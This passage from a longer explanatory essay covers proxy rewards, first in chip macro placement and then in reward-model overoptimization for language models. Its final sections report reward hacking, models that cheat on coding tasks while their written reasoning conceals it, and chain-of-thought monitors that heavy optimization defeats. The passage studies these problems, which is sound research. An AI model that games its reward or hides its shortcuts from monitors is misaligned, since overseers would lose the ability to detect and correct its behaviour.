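Both teams estimated congestion with a formula called RUDY, which spreads each net's wire evenly over its bounding rectangle. Because the chip's area is fixed, the average estimate falls when wirelength falls, but the peak can rise. A net with a 10-by-10 rectangle has 20 units of wire over 100 squares, or 0.2 per square. If the rectangle shrinks to 5 by 5, the net has 10 units over 25 squares, or 0.4 per square, and many such nets in one place could block the router. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2024) decided not to use RUDY in *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer* because it is inaccurate and sometimes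 rises and falls with wirelength.

Zhou's team also finished the layouts of 19 ChiPBench circuits. Of five placers, RollPlace had the best average rank for both final wirelength and congestion, so its advantage did not depend on RUDY. But Hier-RTLMP, an OpenROAD placer that accounts for how data moves through the circuit, had the best ranks for timing, measured by worst and total negative slack.

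For these tests, RollPlace grouped the standard cells into 64 clusters and placed them along with the macros. It had the worst average rank for macro wirelength and the best for the wirelength of the whole circuit. This supports the ChiPBench finding that macro wirelength is a poor score because it leaves out most of the parts.

Less wire does not always mean less congestion. Experienced engineers put macros near the edges of a chip, because macros in the middle divide the remaining space and force wires to go around them. The 2024 paper by Xue's team added a term for this to the reward. For a macro at (x, y) on a chip of width X and height Y, the program tries to reduce

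min(x, X − x) + min(y, Y − y)

which is the distance to the nearest side edge plus the distance to the top or bottom. They finished the layouts with commercial software and compared them with MaskPlace's. Horizontal congestion overflow, the wiring demand that exceeds the available space, fell by 73% and vertical overflow by 39%. Total negative slack improved by 38%, and even routed wirelength fell by 17%. The new term doesn't deserve all the credit, because the program also adjusted existing layouts instead of starting from an empty chip.

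### The dispute over Google's method

Mirhoseini and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their method took less than six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers in power, speed and area. Google has used it to design its TPUs, the chips that run many of its AI models.

In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt parts missing from Google's public code and tested the method on open circuits. They found that simulated annealing, a much older method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones, often reached a lower proxy cost than Google's method, and that proxy cost correlated only weakly with the quality of the finished layouts.

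Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, went further in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). He argued that Google's method was slower than existing ones and produced worse results, and that the *Nature* paper left out data and details needed to check it.

*Nature*'s editors warned readers in 2023 that critics had questioned the paper's claims. In September 2024 the journal published an addendum in which the authors described the method, now called AlphaChip, in more detail and released a trained model.

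Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied to both critiques in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They objected that Cheng's team had not pre-trained the program on other chips, had used far less computing power, had stopped training too early and had tested circuits in outdated manufacturing technologies. They also pointed out that Markov had run no new experiments and worked for Synopsys, which sells chip design software.

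The lack of pre-training is a serious limitation, because the method is supposed to improve with experience. But Google did not release a pre-trained model until 2024, which made a fair test harder. Cheng's group later published an updated assessment that included pre-training. Chen and Han still describe AlphaChip's reproducibility as debated.

Most of the reply concerns how well AlphaChip can minimize its proxy cost. If proxy cost is only weakly related to chip speed, more training could lower it without making the chip faster. Goldie and colleagues answered that the correlations Cheng's team found were weak but mostly positive. Such a proxy could still help engineers reject bad layouts, even if it can't help them choose the best of the good ones.

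Unlike deployed chips, public benchmarks let anyone run several placers on the same circuit and compare the finished layouts. But the open circuits are small and use old technology, and the result depends on how well the testers run each method. ChiPBench doesn't settle the dispute over AlphaChip because Wang and colleagues did not test AlphaChip. They chose newer reinforcement learning methods that strictly prevent macros from overlapping.

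A deployed chip shows that a layout was good enough to manufacture after engineers and other software had finished with it. This is stronger evidence that the method works on modern chips than a benchmark result is. But companies manufacture only the layouts they accept, so the chips can't show how often the method fails. They also can't show how good a rival's layout would have been. When Google announced AlphaChip's name in 2024, it compared the layouts with its engineers' by wirelength. Wirelength is part of the score, so the comparison provides little evidence about the qualities the score leaves out.

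### Putting timing into the score

Chen and Han studied how early one can predict which layout will have the best timing. They used Hier-RTLMP to make 20 layouts for each of ten circuits and finished all 200. The table shows how well each earlier measurement predicted the layouts' ranking by final worst negative slack.

| Measurement | Rank correlation | Average time per layout |
|---|---|---|
| Half-perimeter wirelength | −0.03 | under 1 minute |
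| Timing before the clock tree | 0.05 | 5 minutes |
| Timing after the clock tree | 0.38 | 8 minutes |
| Timing after global routing | 0.86 | 12 minutes |

Wirelength predicted final timing no better than guessing. The early timing estimate was only slightly better, so a score can include timing but measure it too early to be useful. The 20 layouts of each circuit may have been fairly similar, because they all came from the same placer with different settings. A wider range of layouts might show a stronger relationship between wirelength and timing.

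The pair then trained a neural network to predict timing after global routing, using 5,000 layouts of ten circuits. The training data came from OpenROAD's calculations, not from experts' layouts or judgments. They added the network's predictions to DREAMPlace's usual score:

score = wirelength + a · density + b · (predicted worst slack + predicted total slack)

Here, a and b are weights, and the slack terms are larger when timing is worse. The resulting program, PPAPlace, also adjusts the macros again after placement to improve the predicted timing. The next table gives average results relative to Hier-RTLMP for five circuits outside the training data.

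| Placer | Worst negative slack | Total negative slack |
|---|---|---|
| DREAMPlace | 1.61 | 1.92 |
| DREAMPlace with predicted timing | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| The same, with final adjustment | 0.78 | 0.49 |

With predicted timing added to the score, routed wirelength stayed within 3% of DREAMPlace's usual result. The ordinary search had therefore made timing much worse while saving little or no wire, so much of the timing loss may have been drift. Similarly, Amir's stiffest bracket was only a little stiffer but a lot weaker.

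PPAPlace would probably do worse on unfamiliar designs than it did in these tests. Three of the five test circuits are closely related to training circuits. On those three, PPAPlace's total negative slack was 59% lower than Hier-RTLMP's, compared with 38% lower on the other two. Chen and Han also chose the weight b by trying four values on one of the test circuits.

The network's predictions became unreliable when the search relied on them too heavily. On a circuit called swerv_wrapper, the final adjustment improved the real worst negative slack from 0.82 to 0.76 over 20 steps, but the slack got worse after step 22 because the layout no longer resembled the training data. Similarly, raising the weight b from 0.001 to 0.01 improved the slack from 0.92 to 0.82, but raising it further to 0.05 worsened it to 0.90. Running the final adjustment for too long did little damage, with a slack of 0.77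 after 50 steps compared with 0.76 after 30. The program limits such damage by keeping the layout with the best predicted timing, even if it isn't the last one.

### The case for keeping wirelength

In *See it to Place it*, Uchendu, Goel and colleagues (2026) defend wirelength as the target. Two of them, Ebrahim Songhori and Joe Wenjie Jiang, also worked on Google's 2021 method. The paper argues that finishing a realistic design can take weeks, far too slow for a search that tries thousands of layouts. Final timing also depends on choices made after placement, and many public circuits lack the data needed to calculate it. Wirelength is at least a physical cause of delay and power use, since longer wires have more resistance and capacitance.

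In their system, VeoPlace, a Gemini model uses earlier layouts and their scores to suggest positions for up to 256 macros. DREAMPlace pulls those macros gently toward the suggested positions while it minimizes wirelength. On eight large circuits, this reduced wirelength by 0.5 to 4.4% compared with DREAMPlace alone. In runs with an earlier Gemini model, estimated congestion improved on four circuits and got worse on the other four. Small savings in wirelength evidently don't reduce congestion as reliably as the large ones Lee's team achieved.

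Uchendu and colleagues also finished the layouts of four circuits. VeoPlace had the best or equal best total negative slack on all four, but we can learn very little from three of the comparisons. On one circuit, nearly every placer met all the timing requirements. On another, every placer missed one requirement. On the largest, each placer missed 259,747 requirements, and the best and worst totals differed by less than 0.2%.

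On the remaining circuit, ariane133, VeoPlace used 13% less wire than Hier-RTLMP and had 24% less total negative slack. Across the six placers on this circuit, less wire generally went with better timing (rank correlation 0.89), but in the ChiPBench results for the same circuit, less wire went with worse timing.

The two studies used different sets of placers and some different software versions, but results vary widely even for a single placer. On ariane133, DREAMPlace's worst negative slack was 2.9 times Hier-RTLMP's in Chen and Han's comparison, 1.7 times in Zhou and colleagues' and 0.9 times in Uchendu and colleagues'. Versions and settings can therefore matter as much as the choice of placer, and a timing result for one circuit is weak evidence for or against wirelength as a score.

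## Experiments that optimize a learned reward model

Like PPAPlace's timing network, a language model's reward model can become unreliable when optimization moves too far from its training data. The failure is harder to measure in language models because no simulator can calculate an answer's true quality, so researchers usually use a larger reward model as the judge.

### A large model in place of people

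Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can be optimized against a reward model before its answers get worse. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters and supplied the "gold" reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. The team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a language model against each proxy.

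They measured optimization strength by KL divergence. For best-of-n selection it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is the natural one, and the unit is the nat. With d as the square root of KL, two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward over the starting model:

best-of-n: d(A − B · d)

reinforcement learning: d(A − B · log d)

The constants A and B differ between the two methods and between reward models. A larger A makes the gold reward rise faster at first, and a larger B makes it peak sooner. The table shows the results of the best-of-n formula for the illustrative values A = 1 and B = 0.25.

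| Samples (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at about 150 samples per prompt, but ten samples already give 83% of the peak gain. At 1,000 samples, the gain is only 5% below its peak, and losing all of it would take 24 million samples.

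Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted an experiment with up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they already had. The logarithm in the second formula is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied that formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. The formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d.

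With the same A and B, the reinforcement learning formula would not peak until d is about 20, a KL of roughly 400 nats. The two methods' constants aren't comparable, but in the experiments reinforcement learning did use far more KL, both while gold reward rose and while it fell. KL is therefore a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimize. The methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

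### Bigger reward models and more data

Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, A hardly changed as the proxy grew, while B fell steadily, so a larger proxy mainly delayed the decline in gold reward.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences little better than chance. Using four times as much data substantially improved the gold reward, but going through the same data four times didn't improve it.

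Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for a 6-billion-parameter language model as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one. The larger model gained less from optimization, presumably because it started out better. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes. They also warn that their formulas may break down for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

They found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple selection problem. Suppose the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of 100 random answers is then about 2.5σ above average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9σ. The value of finding the best answer grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers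 and give no information about the rest. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain under a KL limit of K is at most

σ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

When K is the smaller term, the developer could gain by optimizing harder. Once the data term is smaller, further optimization can't raise this ceiling and may exploit errors in the proxy. They also proved that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same form, with the square root of M in place of M. Together, these results imply that doubling the comparisons justifies sampling roughly 1.4 to 2 times as many answers.

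To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy could reach with up to 8,192 samples. A straight line in √(log M) explained 95 to 99% of the variation across ten settings, including some where random noise had flipped a third of the labels. But for the smallest proxy, a line in log M fit about as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns to data than for the square root.

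Neither study measures errors that the gold model shares with its proxies. Because no humans scored the answers, the studies also can't detect cases where human judges prefer an answer that only looks good. Real overoptimization could begin earlier than it does in these curves.

### Why the gold reward falls

A proxy can be inaccurate without doing harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks answers correctly, so extra samples can't lower the average true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) says that true reward inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n, but this can be true only under some condition on the proxy's errors.

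*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied the size of the largest errors in a proxy reward U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. If X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of X exceeding a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises, a language model can reach an arbitrarily high average U with almost no KL divergence and almost no gain in V.

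For example, suppose an error larger than x has probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. If training makes them occur once in a hundred answers, the average proxy reward rises by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Making errors above a million occur once in 100,000 answers gives the same increase with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. The other answers stay as they were, so the average true value barely changes. If the errors followed a normal distribution with the same variance, an increase of 15 would require at least 150 nats.

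A KL penalty therefore can't reliably prevent this kind of failure, though it works much better when the errors are light-tailed. If those errors are also independent of V, and V has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores. The scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model were approximately normal in appearance. They also searched for high-scoring sequences, but the best one scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, and was extremely unlikely. A model that used it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in reward at a KL divergence of 13 nats. A stronger search could still find larger errors.

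If tails are usually light, they don't explain the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and true value are not independent, because the answers that a proxy overrates most tend to be worse than average. Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can be a problem. In their example, true value V is normal with standard deviation 1, and the proxy makes errors only for mediocre answers, those with V between −1 and 1. These errors have a standard deviation of 2. When the threshold for the proxy score U is very high, nearly every selected answer is a mediocre one with a large positive error. They give the limiting value of V as 0, while direct calculation gives 1, but in either case V stops growing as the threshold rises.

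Gao and colleagues offer the compatible explanation that the optimized answers no longer resemble those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy learns to reward length. Optimization then produces answers far longer than any in the data, and the extra length no longer helps. They attribute B mainly to this effect, called extremal Goodhart, and the shortfall in A to ordinary noise, or regressional Goodhart.

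### Penalties for moving too far

Gao's team found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. The penalty made the run end at a lower KL but did not raise the gold reward at any given KL. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, looked for a better penalty, starting from how people choose proxies. In a traffic simulation, the true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. But a program that maximized average speed made its cars block the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the drivers behind the blockage waited indefinitely.

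They define a proxy by its correlation r with the true reward in the situations that a starting policy produces. They then prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the starting policy. χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how much the mix of situations and actions has changed. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the same proxy gain no longer guarantees any true gain.

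The chi-squared divergence penalizes rare behavior much more heavily than KL does. Making an answer 1,000 times as likely adds 6.9 to the KL divergence for each time the new model gives that answer, and 999 to the chi-squared divergence. In the heavy-tailed example above, the change with a KL of 0.15 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

The table gives the true reward (higher is better) in five environments. The usual KL penalty compares only the actions taken in each situation. The chi-squared penalty in the last column also compares how often each situation occurs.

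| Environment | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Optimization without a penalty produced a worse policy than the starting one every time. The difference between penalties was largest for insulin, where slightly reducing the dose at each step is a small change in behavior but gradually moves the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The two penalties gave nearly the same result for the language model, where each answer is a single action and there is no sequence of situations to drift through.

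These results are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report the best of several penalty strengths, which a developer could not identify without knowing the true reward. Staying close to the starting policy also limits what a program can achieve. In the pandemic simulation, training directly on the true reward reached −2.65, far above any result from training on the proxy with a penalty.

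### Several reward models at once

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Suppose five models score an off-topic answer 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and all score a decent answer 0.9. The off-topic answer has the higher average, 1 to 0.9. Using the minimum score instead ranks the decent answer first, 0.9 to 0. Subtracting half the variance from the average does too, 0.9 to −1.

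In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested all three rules with five small reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They mislabeled a quarter of the training pairs to imitate disagreement among human judges. With best-of-n, the plain average led to overoptimization within 12,500 samples, but the two cautious rules did not. Reinforcement learning still overoptimized under the cautious rules until they added a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced the final gold reward.

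In that study, the five models differed only in the random choices made during their final training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also repeated pretraining, the earlier and much more expensive stage in which a network learns from general text. All their reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is evidently a poor predictor of which answers a reward model will score highest under optimization.

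More varied ensembles worked modestly better. In a summarization task, summaries selected using a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in their final training, and to 90% with one whose members also differed in their early training.

Ensembles don't help when every member makes the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences to train a chat assistant. About 8% of the answers in the data contained lists, and the share was similar for preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning, about 50% of the assistant's answers contained lists when the reward came from the ensemble or from any one of three of its five members. The reward models had learned a preference for lists that the human judges had not clearly shown, and their agreement made it look reliable. Far from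 the training data, all five members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Changing the target during training

A developer can also collect fresh preferences on the optimized model's answers, retrain the reward model and continue optimizing. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a reinforcement learning run into k equal rounds should add B · d · log k to the gold reward if A and B stay the same. Going from one round to three would add 1.1 times B · d, and a fourth round would add only another 0.29 times B · d.

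Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small open models. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, and for most methods the gains shrank after the third, roughly as expected from the formula. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds with every method. Training each reward model on all the preferences collected so far worked much better than using only the latest. Restarting from the original language model each round was the safest choice, because a model that overoptimized early often failed to recover.

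Many developers now use a general language model as the judge, with a written list of criteria called a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with a weaker judge and checked the results on other question sets with a stronger one. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31% after 240 steps and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Strictness alone would not explain these declines, because an overly strict judge would have given lower scores throughout training. The stronger judge could still have made errors that changed as the answers changed, so it is not a perfect gold reward.

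Their remedy is to leave out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, then no longer earns a reward every time. Similarly, moving an airfoil's test points at random prevents an optimizer from fitting the design to them. On science questions, leaving out half the criteria reduced the fall to 16 points and left the final score near 53%. The peak was only slightly higher than with all the criteria included, so most of the benefit came after a careful developer would have stopped training.

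Best-of-n selection has similar remedies. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes tuning the selection strength to stop before the true reward declines. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead applies pessimism, which assumes that an uncertain score is probably too high. On grade-school mathematics problems, this method's accuracy kept improving with more samples, while the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell.

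### Engineering designs scored by a trained network

Engineers face the same problem when a test is too slow or expensive to repeat, as with new molecules or alloys. In *offline model-based optimization*, they have a fixed set of designs with measured results and cannot test more during the search. They train a network, called a surrogate, to predict the results, then look for the design with the best prediction.

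A search for the highest prediction favors designs that the surrogate overrates, even if its errors average zero. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally strong and the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 5%. The design with the highest prediction will then look about 16% stronger than it is. With ten designs the overestimate would be about 8%, so a wider search raises the highest prediction without finding a stronger design.

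The search also tends to leave the region that the data cover, which can do more damage. Suppose a part's true strength is 10x − x², where x is the amount of some additive, and engineers have tested values of x from 0 to 4. The best straight line through these results is 6x + 2.7, which is never off by more than 2.7 within the tested range. If the search can go up to x = 10, it will end there, where the line predicts a strength of 63 but the true strength is 0. The best tested part had a strength of 24, and the best possible part, at x = 5, has 25.

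Most remedies resemble those for language models. Engineers can keep the search close to the tested designs, require similar scores from several surrogates, or train the surrogate to give lower scores to untested designs that a search would otherwise favor. A limit of x ≤ 5 would solve the example above, but engineers couldn't identify that limit from the data, which only cover 0 to 4. In the airfoil searches, a minimum-confidence rule reduced but did not eliminate the network's errors.

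### Learning from expert chip layouts

In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) applied learned rewards to macro placement, where experts follow many rules that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. They collected 50 expert-assisted layouts for each of two chip designs, ariane133 and superblue1. They converted each layout into a sequence of moves, as if the expert had placed the macros one at a time.

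Two kinds of reward model learned from these moves. The first learned from preferences, using the same loss as a language model's reward model. Each training pair contained the expert's position for a macro, marked as preferred, and a random legal position. The second learned from demonstrations, by fitting a reward under which the expert's whole sequence of moves would be a good strategy.

The table shows how often each reward gave the expert's move a higher score than a set of random moves. The wirelength column is for the reward used by the earlier placer MaskPlace.

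| Design | Used in training | Random model | Wirelength | Demonstrations | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ariane133 | yes | 2% | 54% | 77% | 99% |
| superblue1 | yes | 4% | 12% | 78% | 100% |
| ariane136 | no | 7% | 45% | 64% | 99% |
| superblue18 | no | 9% | 14% | 38% | 9% |

The preference-trained model was nearly perfect on the training designs and on ariane136, which closely resembles ariane133. On superblue18, which differs a lot from superblue1, it did no better than the random model. The demonstration-trained model was less accurate on familiar designs but kept some of its accuracy on the unfamiliar one.

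Chen and colleagues then trained a placement program on each reward and compared the results on 12 designs that supplied no training layouts. They ranked the finished layouts on wirelength, congestion, timing and similar measures. Across two benchmarks, the demonstration-trained reward had a better average rank than the preference-trained reward on 10 of 11 measures, and it beat the wirelength reward on all 11. The preference-trained reward beat the wirelength reward on all six measures in the benchmark that includes superblue18, but on only one of five in the other benchmark, with one tie.

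Accuracy on expert moves poorly predicted layout quality. On superblue18, the preference-trained reward had an accuracy of 9% but produced a better layout than the wirelength reward on all six measures. Its layout also beat the demonstration-trained reward's on four of them. A macro can have many good positions besides the expert's, so a reward may fail to pick the expert's position but still score other good positions highly.

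High accuracy did not guarantee a good layout either. On superblue1, the preference-trained reward identified the expert's move every time, but its layout had a horizontal congestion overflow of 5.01%, compared with 4.61% for the wirelength reward's layout and 0.28% for the expert's. On ariane133, its layout broke 59 manufacturing rules, compared with 17 for the expert's. Chen and colleagues attribute the ariane133 result to overfitting.

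The training pairs may also have been too easy. A random position for a macro is usually bad, so the model could learn to recognize random positions without learning what separates a good layout from a mediocre one. During the search, the program would then have to choose among plausible positions that the model had never learned to compare. The study does not report how layout quality changed during training, so the congestion on superblue1 could come from optimizing the reward too hard or from a reward that was wrong about congestion from the start.

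## Qualities of language models that training did not score

Chip designers can measure congestion in a finished layout whether or not the reward included it. Similarly, researchers have measured traits of language models before and after training that did not score those traits.

The reward in these studies comes from a learned reward model or an automatic check. A reward model scores the whole answer, so a trait such as tone may affect the score even if nobody intended it to. An automatic check compares the final number in a math solution with the known answer, or runs tests on a program. The check is usually more accurate about the result than a reward model, but the text leading up to the result doesn't directly affect the reward.

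### Solutions that are hard to check

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) trained a language model on grade-school math problems, rewarding it when an automatic check found its final answer correct. The model got more answers right, but its solutions became harder to follow. When people with limited time judged whether solutions were correct, they made nearly twice as many errors on heavily optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

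Kirchner and colleagues then changed the reward. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They rewarded the large model in one role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in another for incorrect solutions that fooled it. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people judged solutions from the first role more accurately. No one rated readability during this training, so it improved as a side effect of making solutions easier for the verifier to follow.

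Accuracy rose less when training used the new reward than when it rewarded only correctness. This suggests that the original training had sacrificed readability for accuracy, though the more complicated training method may explain part of the difference. AlphaEvolve used an automatic score to select programs, and its code stayed readable, but it did not use the score to retrain the language models that wrote the code.

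### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have another model read it, for signs of misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends this monitoring but warns that developers' choices during training could easily ruin it.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model that learned to reason almost entirely from automatic checks of its answers and their format. Its accuracy on a hard math competition rose from about 16% to above 70%, but its reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages within the same solution. In a later model, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly reduced accuracy. The small loss is consistent with drift, but Neth's example showed that restoring a little of a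 traded quality can also cause only a small loss.

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Arun Jose (2025) looked for the same problem in 14 models. Most wrote some reasoning that neither people nor other models could follow, then gave a readable answer. Claude models were the exception. Jose also had models answer the same questions repeatedly and found no correlation between how readable an attempt was and whether it succeeded. If unreadable reasoning helped, the more readable attempts should have done worse, so this result also points to drift.

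Another of Jose's tests suggests that the unreadable parts of the reasoning did help. When he made models continue from only the readable parts, accuracy fell by 53%. But deleting half of a readable argument might also disrupt a model's reasoning.

Reasoning can also be readable but misleading. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers told open models about weaknesses in a coding task and trained them with reinforcement learning. The models learned to exploit the weaknesses, even when explicitly told not to. A follow-up by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compares two of these runs. The model's reasoning matched its behavior in the run without a KL penalty, but in the run with the penalty, the model could write about solving the problem properly and then cheat.

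A likely explanation is that the penalty covers every word, including the reasoning. Before training, a model told not to cheat would rarely have written about cheating, so each sentence that plans a cheat adds to the penalty. The cheat itself may be a single line of code, so the model can raise its reward with the least added penalty by changing that line and leaving its reasoning as it was. If this is right, a standard remedy for overoptimization can damage a quality that neither the reward nor the penalty was meant to affect. The evidence so far is a small set of experiments.

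Newer models may depend less on written reasoning. According to Transformer, an AI news publication, UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems without writing any reasoning, including some that would take a human expert about half an hour. OpenAI's safety overview concluded that such models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, based mostly on tests in which the models did so when told to. The same overview reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. These results do not show which part of the training was responsible.

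### Penalizing the sign of a problem

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the most informative case, a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

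Suppose the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts. Then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 were silent and 89 were open. By the end there were 126, with 46 silent and 80 open. Silent shortcuts quadrupled, while open ones fell by only about 10%. Anyone who relied on the 61% figure would have thought cheating was disappearing.

In a comparable Google run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Both runs were small and did not involve Google's production models, so the exact percentages may differ in larger runs.

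Before mentions of shortcuts were penalized, a mention was a fairly reliable sign that the model had taken a shortcut, because nothing in the reward encouraged doing either without the other. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and writing about them less keeps all the reward that shortcuts earn.

A simple model shows how the result depends on optimization strength. Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests 60% of the time and a shortcut 90%, a pass earns 1 point, and mentioning a shortcut loses 0.5 points. The average reward is 0.6 for an honest attempt, 0.4 for a shortcut that is mentioned and 0.9 for one that is not. The table shows the results of applying the Boltzmann optimizer from the section on formal models, with strength k, to a language model that initially takes shortcuts 40% of the time and mentions nearly all of them.

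| | Honest attempt | Open shortcut | Silent shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 35.5% | 4.5% |
| Penalty, k = 3 | 66% | 22% | 12% |
| Penalty, k = 10 | 39% | 3% | 58% |
| No penalty, k = 10 | 7% | 83% | 10% |

The penalty helps at first, because honest attempts are common and silent shortcuts, which the model's reasoning doesn't mention, are still rare. With more optimization, silent shortcuts become dominant. The model still takes fewer shortcuts than it would without the penalty, but a monitor that reads its reasoning would now miss almost all of them.

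*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found a similar pattern in a real coding agent. A second language model that read the agent's reasoning caught cheating far better than a monitor that saw only the agent's actions and outputs. When the researchers added the reasoning monitor to the reward, light optimization produced a more capable and better-behaved agent. With heavy optimization, the agent kept cheating at a significant rate but stopped revealing it in its reasoning.

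### Variety of answers

Given the same prompt many times, a model should write different stories and ideally try different approaches to a math problem. Rewards usually score one answer at a time, so they don't measure this variety.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained only on example answers with models further trained by reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. The further-trained models produced considerably less varied answers.

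The usual objective, average reward minus a KL penalty of weight β, helps explain why. Its exact solution is the Boltzmann optimizer with k = 1/β, so two answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions. But a learned reward model rarely gives two answers the same score. Suppose two stories start out equally likely, one scores half a point higher, and β is 0.1. Then k is 10, and the higher-scoring story becomes about 148 times as likely as the other (e^(10 × 0.5)), so it appears more than 99% of the time. Training has removed almost all the variety because of a half-point difference that may be only noise in the reward model.

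When an automatic check sets the reward, all correct answers are rewarded equally, so the variety among them can change without affecting the reward. It often shrinks, because a model that happens to find one method early is rewarded for it and uses it more, which leaves fewer chances to find another.

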